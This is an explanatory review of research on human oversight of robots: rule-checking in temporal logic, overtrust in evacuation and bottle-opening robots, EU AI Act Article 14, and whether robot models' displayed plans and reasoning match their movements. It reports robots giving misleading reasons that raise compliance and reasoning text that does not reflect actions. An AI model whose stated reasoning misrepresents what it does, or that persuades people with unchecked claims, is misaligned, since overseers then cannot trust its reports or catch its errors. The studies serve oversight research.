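One group only read the rules. The other two had to draw paths on the map before they answered. They needed three winning paths that obeyed a rule to call it valid, but only one losing path that obeyed it to call it invalid, because one counterexample proves a rule invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

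| Group | Answers right | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. After the researchers excluded eight people who gave up, each group had about 15 members, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, drawing paths roughly doubled the time for a gain of at most five points.

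When the software didn't check the paths people drew, 34% broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Paths that obeyed the rule could also mislead people. People who wrongly approved an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn such paths than people who rejected it. They had found three winning paths, but the rule could still allow a losing one. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rule would stop it.

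The rise from 45% to 65% doesn't show that people got better at the task, because the second experiment had two possible answers instead of three, which raised the expected score for random guessing from 33% to 50%. Participants scored about 18% of the way from guessing to perfect in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Even these figures aren't really comparable, because the second experiment had a simpler game but longer rules, and it excluded people who gave up.

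The approval bias didn't clearly recur either. In the second experiment, people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid rules.

### What people misread

Some errors come from misunderstanding the logic itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied these errors in linear temporal logic, a related language that counts time in steps and has no measured quantities. The project began when two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

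They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew something about the language. When translating short formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was much harder, and students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

The table shows three common misreadings. U means "until", and the arrow means "if … then". The dock and motor examples come from *Eventually, Understanding* by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, and the third robot is invented.

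| Formula | What it requires | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| in dock U battery full | The robot stays in the dock until the battery is full, and the battery does fill up | The battery might never fill up |
| motor on U at destination | The motor runs until the robot arrives, and may keep running afterwards | The motor stops on arrival |
| person nearby → arm still | If a person is nearby at the first step, the arm is still at that step | The arm is still whenever a person is nearby |

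The last misreading is the most worrying for supervision. Without a G in front, the rule protects nobody after the first step. A reader who assumes the missing "always" will approve it, and the planner will then follow the formula as written.

Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every case except one, in which the sequences did not satisfy the formula. This fits the idea that people find it easier to confirm that a rule has been followed than to notice a violation.

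### Checking a rule without reading the formula

People find formulas harder to write than to read, so a language model could write the formula and a person could check it. Language models already do the writing in planners that turn spoken requests into formal goals.

In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) translate the formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. In their example, a user asks for a projector blind to remain closed for the next five minutes, and the model writes F[0,300](blind closed). Translated back into English, this formula requires the blind to be closed only "at some point" in the next 300 seconds. The user objects, and the model replaces F with G.

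In tests with seven language models, users accepted a formula in 72% of 280 sessions, and in at least 92.5% of sessions with each of the four strongest models. Some of the accepted formulas may have contained mistakes that users overlooked. Experts confirmed that 629 of 634 automatically accepted formulas were correct, but this doesn't show how many errors users would catch.

An English version is probably most useful when the mistake is in the sentence itself, as with the blind. It helps less when every sentence sounds right and the fault lies in what the rule allows. Hurley and colleagues left out English translations because earlier research had found that they encouraged readers to replace strict logic with everyday reasoning. As an alternative to English, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends drawing formulas as timelines so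 that developers without formal training can check what a model wrote.

A different approach is to let people judge events instead of rules. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that starts with several candidate formulas. Suppose Maria asks the robot to put her mug on the table, and the candidates include these two:

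- F(mug on table), which requires the mug to be on the table at least once
- F(G(mug on table)), which requires it to get there and stay there

The tool looks for a sequence of events that one formula allows and the other forbids. For example, the robot puts the mug on the table and then takes it back to the shelf. If Maria rejects this sequence, that counts as a vote against the formula that allows it, and two votes against a formula eliminate it. She never has to read any logic. If she eliminates every formula, the tool reports that something is wrong.

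Fifty online participants with little or no knowledge of temporal logic used PICK on three problems about coloured lights. They reached the right formula 56% of the time, while people trained in the logic did so 43% and 44% of the time on the same problems in two earlier studies. The comparison gives PICK an advantage, because the trained people had to write their formulas from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included the right one.

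The paper's experiment on access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with a document or computer, offers a fairer comparison. One group of 50 chose from a list of policies, and another 50 judged examples without seeing the list.

| Policy | Chose from the list | Judged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 64% |

Only the accounting difference was statistically significant on its own, but all three differences were in the same direction. People who judged examples were also two to four times as likely to eliminate every policy, including the right one. Rejecting every policy is inconvenient but safer than approving one that is subtly wrong.

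Judging examples takes some effort. The three problems about lights needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements each, so a household with 20 rules might need about 200. People also mislabel examples, so *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has users choose between descriptions of behaviour instead. In *CEDAR* (2026), software uses a person's counterexamples to learn rules for a Minecraft character, such as "sleep at night". The paper warns that one wrong counterexample can teach it the wrong rule. Only one person, a researcher on the project, supplied counterexamples, so it's unclear how ordinary users would do.

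### Proving that a plan obeys a rule

A reasonable objection to both capture-the-flag experiments is that nobody should do this work by hand, because a program called a model checker can prove facts about everything a system might do. Given the map, the rule and the winning condition, it could have settled every case.

Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose a goal that a program could test because they needed to know which answers were right. The task stood in for a harder one, in which nobody has written the goal down.

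Engineers call these two jobs verification and validation. Verification checks whether a robot's behaviour meets the written requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are what people want. Software could verify that every path the robot might take satisfies F(mug on table). But it wouldn't check that the mug stays there, which Maria also wants, unless someone added that to the requirements. Someone would then have to check the new requirement too.

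Automatic checks can catch some badly written rules. A vacuity check, for example, looks for rules that are true for trivial reasons, such as "if the robot is in the garage, it stops" in a home without a garage. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a rule can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

Experts might do better than these experiments suggest. Only seven participants in the second experiment rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and neither experiment tested engineers using their own tools on a system they knew. Both papers also suggest that auditors or lawyers, who are used to looking for loopholes, may have more relevant skills than logicians, but nobody seems to have tested this.

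Software could also choose which paths people look at. Signal temporal logic can score the margin by which a path satisfies a rule, called its robustness. If the rule requires a path to stay more than one square from red, a path whose closest point is three squares away has a robustness of two. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that uses such scores to pick out simulated robot runs for people to watch, since they don't have time to watch hundreds. Hurley and colleagues similarly propose showing people the paths that only just satisfy a rule.

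This should help when a limit is slightly wrong, such as when one square from red is too close. It is less likely to reveal a missing requirement. The score for the flag rule is the smaller of its two margins, and the margin for reaching the flag can't exceed one. The path that stops on the flag and loses the game therefore gets the highest possible score, so a tool that looked for narrow margins would be unlikely to show it, though most people would probably spot the problem immediately if they saw it.

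## Trust without good grounds: a fire evacuation and a bottle-opening robot

In one of the capture-the-flag experiments, people read a robot's rules but approved them too readily. People may also trust a robot without checking anything, even after it has failed in front of them. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech introduced 26 people to a guide robot, which lost its way in front of half of them. A few minutes later there seemed to be a fire, and all 26 followed the robot.

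The evacuation robot didn't display a map or a plan, so the experiment shows how strong overtrust can be, but not how a display affects it. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues tested displays in *A tale of two explanations* (2019), using a robot that opened medicine bottles. They measured whether the displays raised trust, but raising trust helps only if the robot is trustworthy.

### The robot in the smoke

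Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers were mostly college students, and the researchers did not tell them the study's real purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each person to a meeting room. For half of the people in the main study, it went into the wrong room on the way and drove in a circle twice.

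Each person closed the meeting room door, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the person opened the door, the robot was there with its red lights on, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The person had never used that exit and it had no sign, although exit signs marked the door they had come in by, as Robinette explained in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016).

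The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost, but all 13 people who had seen this happen followed it. The group was small, though, and even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake either. Gizmodo points out that people may have thought the robot's designers had programmed it to choose the best exit, which could be the back one if, for example, the fire was near the front door. People who reasoned this way relied on the robot without evidence, but the back exit did exist.

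### A broken robot and a dark room

The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For ten of them, the robot broke down or got stuck, and an experimenter told several of those ten that it had broken down. For the other six, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

| Test | People | Followed the robot | Stayed beside it | Went to the front door |
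|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot broke down or got stuck | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figures in the second row come from subtracting the other two rows from the totals for all 42 people, which Robinette gave WUSF. Georgia Tech's announcement mentions 42 volunteers and quotes Robinette as saying that all of them followed the robot, but this was true only of the 26 in the main study.

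Following the robot was plainly wrong only in the dark-room test. Two of the six people squeezed past a couch to enter the room, and two left by the way they had come. The other two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and waiting like that could have killed them in a real fire. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. An error during the emergency evidently worried people more than an error beforehand, but four of the six still failed to leave safely.

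### Trust, obedience or not seeing the sign

One objection is that the volunteers didn't believe there was a fire. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, reports low scores for realism. People who thought the smoke was part of the experiment had little to lose by following the robot.

They may also have thought the experimenters wanted them to follow the robot, since the experimenters had just asked them to follow it to the meeting room. A review, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, describes a study in which people obeyed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science.

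An experiment by Booth and others, which Wagner summarises in the slides, avoids this problem because the students didn't know they were in an experiment. A robot asked them to let it through a secure dormitory door, and 80% did so when it had an excuse. Fifteen students later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Opening a door for a robot is different from following one in a fire, but the study suggests that people will go along with a robot even when there is no researcher to please.

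The guide robot's appearance may have mattered too. It had lights, pointing arms and a label stating its job, and the researchers suggest that it became an "authority figure". According to the slides, few people noticed the exit sign. Those who didn't notice it can't have weighed it against the robot's advice, so part of what the researchers call overtrust may have been inattention. For a supervisor, the result is the same, because someone who looks only at the robot won't see the evidence that it is wrong.

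A later article, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021), recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures so that people will obey them. This makes sense if the robot is right, but it would presumably also make people more likely to obey a mistaken robot.

### Why people were warier in simulations

Nobody seems to have repeated the smoke experiment directly. The closest comparisons come from computer simulations, in which a robot's mistakes usually did make people less willing to rely on it.

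In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to escape a virtual maze and could choose whether to use a guide robot. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and people's answers about trust closely matched whether they chose to use the robot.

However, people first had to recognise that the robot was failing. The researchers dropped several kinds of failure after pilot tests because people took too long to notice them. When the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it repeatedly drove into a wall, people didn't realise that anything was wrong. These robots had no display either, but even a simple map of where the robot had searched might have exposed the first failure.

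Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested 480 people in a simulated office. When the robot led the way and nobody else was around, 75% followed it if it had made no mistakes and 60% if it had previously led them in a figure of eight. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. When a crowd ran the other way, those figures fell to 45% and 12%. A previous mistake apparently mattered more when people had someone else to follow.

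The 60% figure is probably the fairest one to compare with the smoke experiment, where all 13 people followed a robot that had got lost. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because frightened people want to hand over responsibility. A simpler possibility is that people in the maze study were asked whether they wanted the robot's help, which gave them a moment to consider its record, while the people in the smoke had the robot in front of them and an alarm sounding.

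Wagner says that physical experiments meant to confirm the simulations have had "mixed results". He also mentions an experiment by another group in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. It is therefore not safe to predict that everyone would obey other robots in other buildings.

### "Because I know the closest exit"

A robot can also talk people into following it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used the same simulated office, with a robot that had already made a mistake and a crowd running the other way. The robot asked people to follow it and gave different reasons:

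| Robot's message | Followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages made a significant difference compared with no message. The "no message" figure came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A longer explanation of what the robot knew was no more persuasive than a short one, and people who received the longer one took about seven seconds longer to leave.

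In the study by Nayyar and colleagues, the most persuasive reason for following the robot was misleading. The two exits were equally far away and people couldn't see either of them, so they had no way to check the claim. The vehicle operators who caught RoboLeader's bad detours, by contrast, could compare its reasons with messages from a commander.

Both exits in this simulation were equally good, so nobody made a wrong choice, and the results can't show whether explanations made people worse at catching errors. But a sentence was enough to make people more willing to follow a robot whose performance hadn't improved. According to Wagner's slides, apologies and promises could similarly restore trust after a mistake, though they worked better just before people chose an exit than straight after the mistake.

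### Two ways to decide how to open a bottle

The robot in the study by Edmonds and colleagues learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. An earlier bottle-opening robot had never learned to push down on child-proof lids, because the recordings it learned from didn't include force. This time the demonstrators wore a glove that measured both force and hand position.

The robot learned two models. One, the symbolic model, is an and-or graph of actions, like the earlier robot's. Given the actions so far, it predicts which action is likely to come next in a successful sequence.

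The haptic model is a neural network that works from touch. A robot's gripper registers different forces from a human hand, so the network first converts the gripper's readings into the equivalent state of a human hand. It then predicts what a demonstrator would have done next in that state.

A program called a generalized Earley parser combines the two. In simplified form, it multiplies their probabilities:

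P(next action) ∝ P(action | actions so far) × P(action | forces and poses)

Suppose the robot has just grasped a child-proof cap. With invented numbers for three possible actions, the result might be:

| Next action | Symbolic model | Haptic model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| Push | 30% | 70% | 62% |
| Pull | 10% | 10% | 3% |

With the symbolic model alone, the robot would twist, and the cap would stay locked. When the robot also accounts for the forces, it pushes first. The actual program applies this idea to whole sequences of actions and considers only those the graph allows.

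The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. It did significantly better with the symbolic and haptic models combined than with either alone, and the two models did not differ significantly overall. The symbolic model was slightly better on an ordinary bottle. The haptic model was better on the hardest bottle, which the robot had to pinch at particular points, but its performance fell more on bottles the robot hadn't seen before.

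### What people saw and what they trusted

Edmonds and colleagues split 150 people into five groups of 30 and showed them two videos of the robot, one of it opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live panel beside the videos, which displayed the symbolic model's planned actions, the forces on the gripper, or both. Red marked a strong force and green marked none. The fifth group read a short summary at the end of each video, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times.

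Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any panel and predicted the robot's next action at several points. Every group did better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing among the eight possible actions.

| What people saw besides the videos | Trust, compared with videos only | Predictions, compared with videos only |
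|---|---|---|
| Symbolic panel | Higher | Better |
| Force panel | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both panels | Higher | Better |
| Text summary | No significant difference | Better |

Accurate prediction is better treated separately from trust, although the researchers use it as a second measure of trust. A person might correctly predict that the robot will twist a cap it should push, and trust it less as a result. In the experiment, too, the text summary improved people's predictions without significantly raising their trust.

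Everyone had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, so the symbolic panel raised trust without any difference in how well the robot performed. The added trust could be justified if the panel showed people that the robot had learned a sensible procedure. People may also have trusted the robot more because the display looked like careful reasoning, and the researchers say it probably gave people a sense that the robot was making rational decisions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants were never asked to predict whether an attempt would fail.

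### The useful part that earned no trust

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that best foster trust are not necessarily those that contribute most to its performance. The haptic model was as useful as the symbolic one overall and more useful on the hardest bottle, but showing people only the forces did not significantly raise their trust.

The evidence for this mismatch is a little weaker than it sounds. The symbolic panel increased trust compared with the videos alone and the force panel did not, but the difference between the two panel groups was not significant. A coloured picture of a gripper may also be a poor way to show what the haptic model does, since it displays the forces but not which action they make more likely. A panel with the text "the cap is still locked, so push" might have done better.

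Even so, designers who choose displays by how much people trust them could end up with an unfaithful one. In the invented example, if Maria's robot used both models but showed only the symbolic one, her screen would show "twist" as the favoured action just before the robot pushed. She might stop a correct movement or, more likely, learn to ignore the screen. Adding the force panel would show her more of how the robot decided. In this experiment, it didn't significantly reduce trust or the accuracy of people's predictions, so there was little reason to leave it out.

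### People who give way to a robot that is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports newer experiments on what people do when a robot contradicts them. In a simulated task, people had to tell enemy combatants from civilians. The robot sometimes disagreed at random, and people reversed their decisions in response, even though the random objections contained no information about the target. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen. People trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one.

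Explanations don't reliably make people more critical. In the medication study by Wang and colleagues, displaying the robot's records lowered the share of people who blamed the user (for example, for misremembering the time) from 50% to 22%, but did not significantly change whether people followed the robot.

In *Let people fail!* (2024), people learned a task by doing it, some with help from an iCub humanoid or a computer program that could explain its suggestions. The researchers think that people with this help hindered their own learning by asking many questions and following the suggestions uncritically. They also suspect that simple explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the task.

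Showing people a system's confidence has had mixed results, and the recent evidence comes mostly from software rather than robots. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI system. Its confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched answers, and the effect depended heavily on the quality of its explanations. The paper also cites medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnoses. A score can help only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong, but neural networks are often highly confident when they are wrong.

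People don't defer to robots about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. They may have felt more qualified than a machine to judge right and wrong, whereas people in a burning building could easily assume that the robot knew the exits better. The study also relied on participants' own accounts of their decisions, and Wagner notes that recordings of people's movements during simulated evacuations often conflict with what they say they did.

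### Making people check

One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* and *Let people fail!* both cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with only giving explanations. In the apartment-price experiments, showing people the model's arithmetic did no harm when they had to write down their own estimate first.

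In a simple forced check, Maria would tap her mug on a picture of the shelf before the screen showed which mug the robot had chosen. If the two didn't match, the robot would wait. An "OK" button would be quicker, but Maria could press it without looking. She would soon resent tapping a picture every time she wanted coffee, so it would be better to save the check for medicines and other items where a mistake could hurt someone.

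Another remedy, which Robinette recommended to WUSF, is for a robot to warn people when it might not be working properly. The one-line notice about an unusual apartment worked well, perhaps because it pointed people to the particular case they needed to check. But a robot can warn only about faults it detects, and one that mistakes a dark room for an exit would presumably give no warning. People could also start to ignore frequent warnings, as Robinette said they do with fire alarms because so many are false.

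*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes changing what the system says according to how much the person trusts it. Earlier research had found that explanations supporting an AI's answer can cause overreliance, so the system would offer them only when trust is too low. This requires a good measure of trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that people's survey answers did not reveal changes in their trust that showed up when they had to supervise a robot while doing a second task. Explanations also stopped affecting trust after people had watched the robot several times.

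Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to build evacuation robots that actively prevent overtrust. Researchers would need to test such a robot in emergencies where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If it were always wrong in the tests, a warning that made everyone ignore it would look like a success, even though the same warning could send people away from the only safe exit when the robot was right.

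### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for standalone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into products that already need safety approval, have until August 2028. The delay did not change the oversight duties.

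Being aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The students who suspected a bomb had a far more specific reason for caution than knowing that people tend to trust machines, and nearly all of them still opened the door. The duty to let people interpret and override the output could help more, if they have something to check it against. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, so it may not apply to a robot that just fetches Maria's coffee.

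## MolmoAct: a learned robot policy that draws its plan

The bottle-opening robot's designers could display its graph of actions on a screen, although the graph was only half of how the robot chose what to do. A vision-language-action model may have no such representation to display. It can act on "bring me my coffee mug" without storing an entry such as "white mug, on the shelf", so if it reaches for the wrong mug, Maria has no label to correct.

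Some designers therefore train the network to produce something readable, such as a sentence or a drawing, before it produces the action. Maria can check this output, but its faithfulness is much harder to assume. Unlike a planner that has only a scene graph to work from, a network that has written "pick up the blue mug" still has the camera image and the instruction, and it may act on those regardless of what it wrote.

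### From a photograph to a path

MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI, draws its plan. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, describe three steps that the model goes through before it moves:

1. It estimates depth, as a 10 × 10 grid of codes covering the camera image. It learned these codes from a separate program that specialises in judging distance.
2. It marks up to five points on the image, from where the gripper is now to where it will be at the end of the task. Joined together, they form a path that a screen can display.
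3. It outputs the movement, with each part of it (such as left or right) rounded to one of 256 values.

In symbols, the probability of the whole sequence is

P(depth, path, action | image, instruction) = P(depth | image, instruction) × P(path | image, instruction, depth) × P(action | image, instruction, depth, path)

The last term matters most to a supervisor because it allows the action to depend directly on the image and the instruction, as well as on the path. The formula therefore holds whether the network follows its path closely or ignores it.

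The training does give the path some connection to real movement. Lee and colleagues used another model to find the gripper in every frame of recorded demonstrations, then trained MolmoAct to predict and draw where the gripper went next. They did not reward it for making the path look sensible.

Maria would probably find a line leading to a mug easier to read than a scene graph, but the line leaves a lot out. It is flat, so a path to the mug looks the same as a path to a sugar bowl directly behind it, and a 10 × 10 depth grid may be too coarse to separate them. The points are evenly spaced in time. The team's recorded demonstrations averaged 112 steps, so the points are about 28 steps apart at the start. If the gripper closes on a mug at step 42, halfway between two points, the line may cut the corner and touch neither mug. The model redraws the path as the robot moves, which adds detail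 to the line, but Maria then has less time to object.

MolmoAct did well for its time. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for π0-FAST, a strong model that doesn't draw a path. On LIBERO's long tasks, the rates were 77.2% and 60.2%. On real robot arms, MolmoAct got 10 percentage points further through one-armed tasks than π0-FAST and 22.7 points further through two-armed ones. The two models differ in many ways besides the path, so these results don't show how much drawing the path helped.

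### Redrawing the path

A user can also draw a path for the robot to follow. The researchers tested this on a problem much like Maria's, with a clean bowl and a dirty one. They told the model to pick up the bowl without saying which, let it choose one, and then tried to redirect it to the other. Drawing a new path scored 75%, with credit given for partial progress. Typing or speaking a new instruction in one's own words scored 33 points lower, and π0-FAST scored another 29 points lower with such instructions. Each model had only 15 trials.

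This is good evidence that a sketch can correct a robot more reliably than a sentence. It is tempting to read it as evidence that MolmoAct follows its own drawings too, but the user's path enters the model by a different route. The software draws it onto the camera image, and the model then goes straight to the action:

P(action | image with the user's path on it, instruction)

The model skips its own depth and path steps, and it learned to follow lines on the image from a separate set of training examples. A test of the model's own path would have to replace the five points it generated with points leading to the other bowl, leave the image unchanged, and track where the arm goes. Nobody seems to have published that test for MolmoAct.

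In another experiment, people did judge paths drawn by MolmoAct itself. In over 1,000 votes, they preferred its paths to those of three other models, including GPT-4o. But the paths were drawn on pictures from the internet, with no robot to follow them, so the votes measured whether a path looked right for the instruction. The experiment didn't test whether people could spot a bad path and stop a robot arm.

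The successor paper, *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), criticizes the first model for being slow, because it had to generate a long string of depth and path codes before every movement. MolmoAct2-Think, the new version that reasons before acting, predicts depth and then the action, without generating a path in between. It saves more time by updating only the parts of the depth grid where the image has changed.

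MolmoAct2 dropped the path and still outperformed strong rivals on seven benchmarks. But the path was the useful part for Maria, because she can't see from a coarse depth map which mug the robot will reach for. The depth map may also have little influence on the robot's actions. It passes through a learned "gate" in each layer of the action network. Each gate starts about 2% open, and training determines how far it opens.

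### Correcting the robot in words

Before MolmoAct drew its plans, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot model to write out its reasoning step by step before acting, in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On its three hardest kinds of task, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, the model succeeded 32% of the time on its own. The researchers then let a person comment on what was going wrong. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the comment, and the robot acted on the new version for the next five steps. Success rose to 80%.

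The person in this experiment didn't have to edit the text, which suits someone like Maria, who would rather say "no, the other one." But the experiment only tested correction. The person knew the task and was watching the robot struggle, so the result doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed a mistake by reading the reasoning beforehand.

Google has moved some of the reasoning into a separate model. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the action model wrote short thoughts between its movements. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the newest version on 30 July 2026. It includes an action model, Gemini Robotics 2, and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. The model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists text as ER 2's only output. According to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model "can explain its thinking and actions".

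That is a description of a feature, not a measurement of faithfulness. If ER 2 plans the task and the action model carries it out, ER 2 can accurately report that it gave the instruction "pick up the blue mug", but it has no special access to how the action model determined where to close the gripper.

### Changing the text and watching the arm

The most direct test of faithfulness is to edit what the robot displays and see whether its actions change to match. Two groups ran this test in 2026 on the same model, DeepThinkVLA, which writes a few sentences before every ten steps of movement. Their results look contradictory at first.

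In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the words. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the robot's reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Robot's reasoning | Success at the original task |
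|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects swapped in | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct reasoning swapped in | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same instruction and differ only in the reasoning, so the reasoning text clearly affects what the arm does. The instruction also has its own effect, because with correct reasoning and a wrong instruction, the robot still performed 38 points below normal. The researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

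In the second row, the text named the wrong objects throughout, but the robot still did the right task three times out of four. A supervisor who stopped the robot because of the text would usually have stopped it when it was about to succeed. However, the researchers had inserted these errors, and the model's own errors may be more closely tied to its actions.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, left the instruction alone and replaced only the reasoning, in 100 simulated episodes:

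| Reasoning the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Stated action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences from the robot's own reasoning was statistically significant. Changing the text changed the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the new text called for.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the network relies on its reasoning mainly when nothing else determines what to do. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the robot always had a correct instruction. Trinh and colleagues also tried wrong reasoning with a correct instruction on three other sets of tasks, where the scene provides more clues about what to do, and success fell by only 3 to 6 points. A test of 100 episodes could easily miss a drop that small. The kind of statement may matter too. Text that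 names an object seems to have some effect on where the arm goes, while text about grasping and releasing has little effect on the fingers. If so, Maria could learn something from "I'm getting the white mug" but very little from "now letting go".

Karnik and colleagues also built a program to catch wrong reasoning as the model writes it. It flagged 84% of the DeepThinkVLA statements that a language model had labeled wrong, and 13% of those labeled right. When the program also steered DeepThinkVLA towards better wording, the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69% to 90%, but task success barely changed (78.9% to 78.3%).

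The same program did help a different model, Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a simulated car. Correct reasoning rose from 76% to 90%, and in the 300 scenes that had been hardest for the model, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The car also slowed down more after the text mentioned braking.

In a further test on navigation, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with a fixed text. The model's score for choosing the right manoeuvre fell from 72% to 12%, while the average error in its planned path grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a text can apparently control the decision a model states much more than the route it plans.

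These results vary so much that I don't think we can call robots that reason in text faithful or unfaithful as a group. Someone has to test each model, and preferably each kind of statement it makes.

### Comparing the plan with the movement

A second kind of test compares the unedited text with what the robot does. It takes less effort and can be run on every task.

Karnik and colleagues compared the intentions in DeepThinkVLA's texts with how the robot's fingers then moved. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. In the movements that followed those texts, the fingers moved the intended way 9.0% of the time, the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and by 2 mm or less the other 76.1% of the time.

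The last figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because each text covers only ten steps and a robot may correctly write "grasp the mug" while its arm is still on the way there. Timing explains the opposite movements less well. When the text mentioned releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the problem in a model whose written plans were right 100% of the time on familiar tasks. Most of its failures on those tasks came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese. A supervisor reading these plans would have been right to approve all of them, but wouldn't have prevented any of the failures.

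Their remedy is to check each movement before the robot makes it. The software generates up to ten movements for each step of the plan and simulates where each would lead. A vision-language model compares the resulting picture with the written plan, and the robot uses the first movement that passes. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of tasks. It also makes the display more useful, because the robot is more likely to follow the plan. But the experiments were run in simulation, so the software could predict every outcome almost perfectly. In a real kitchen, it would need a good model of Maria's shelf. The vision-language model also sometimes misjudged small details of how a gripper touched an object.

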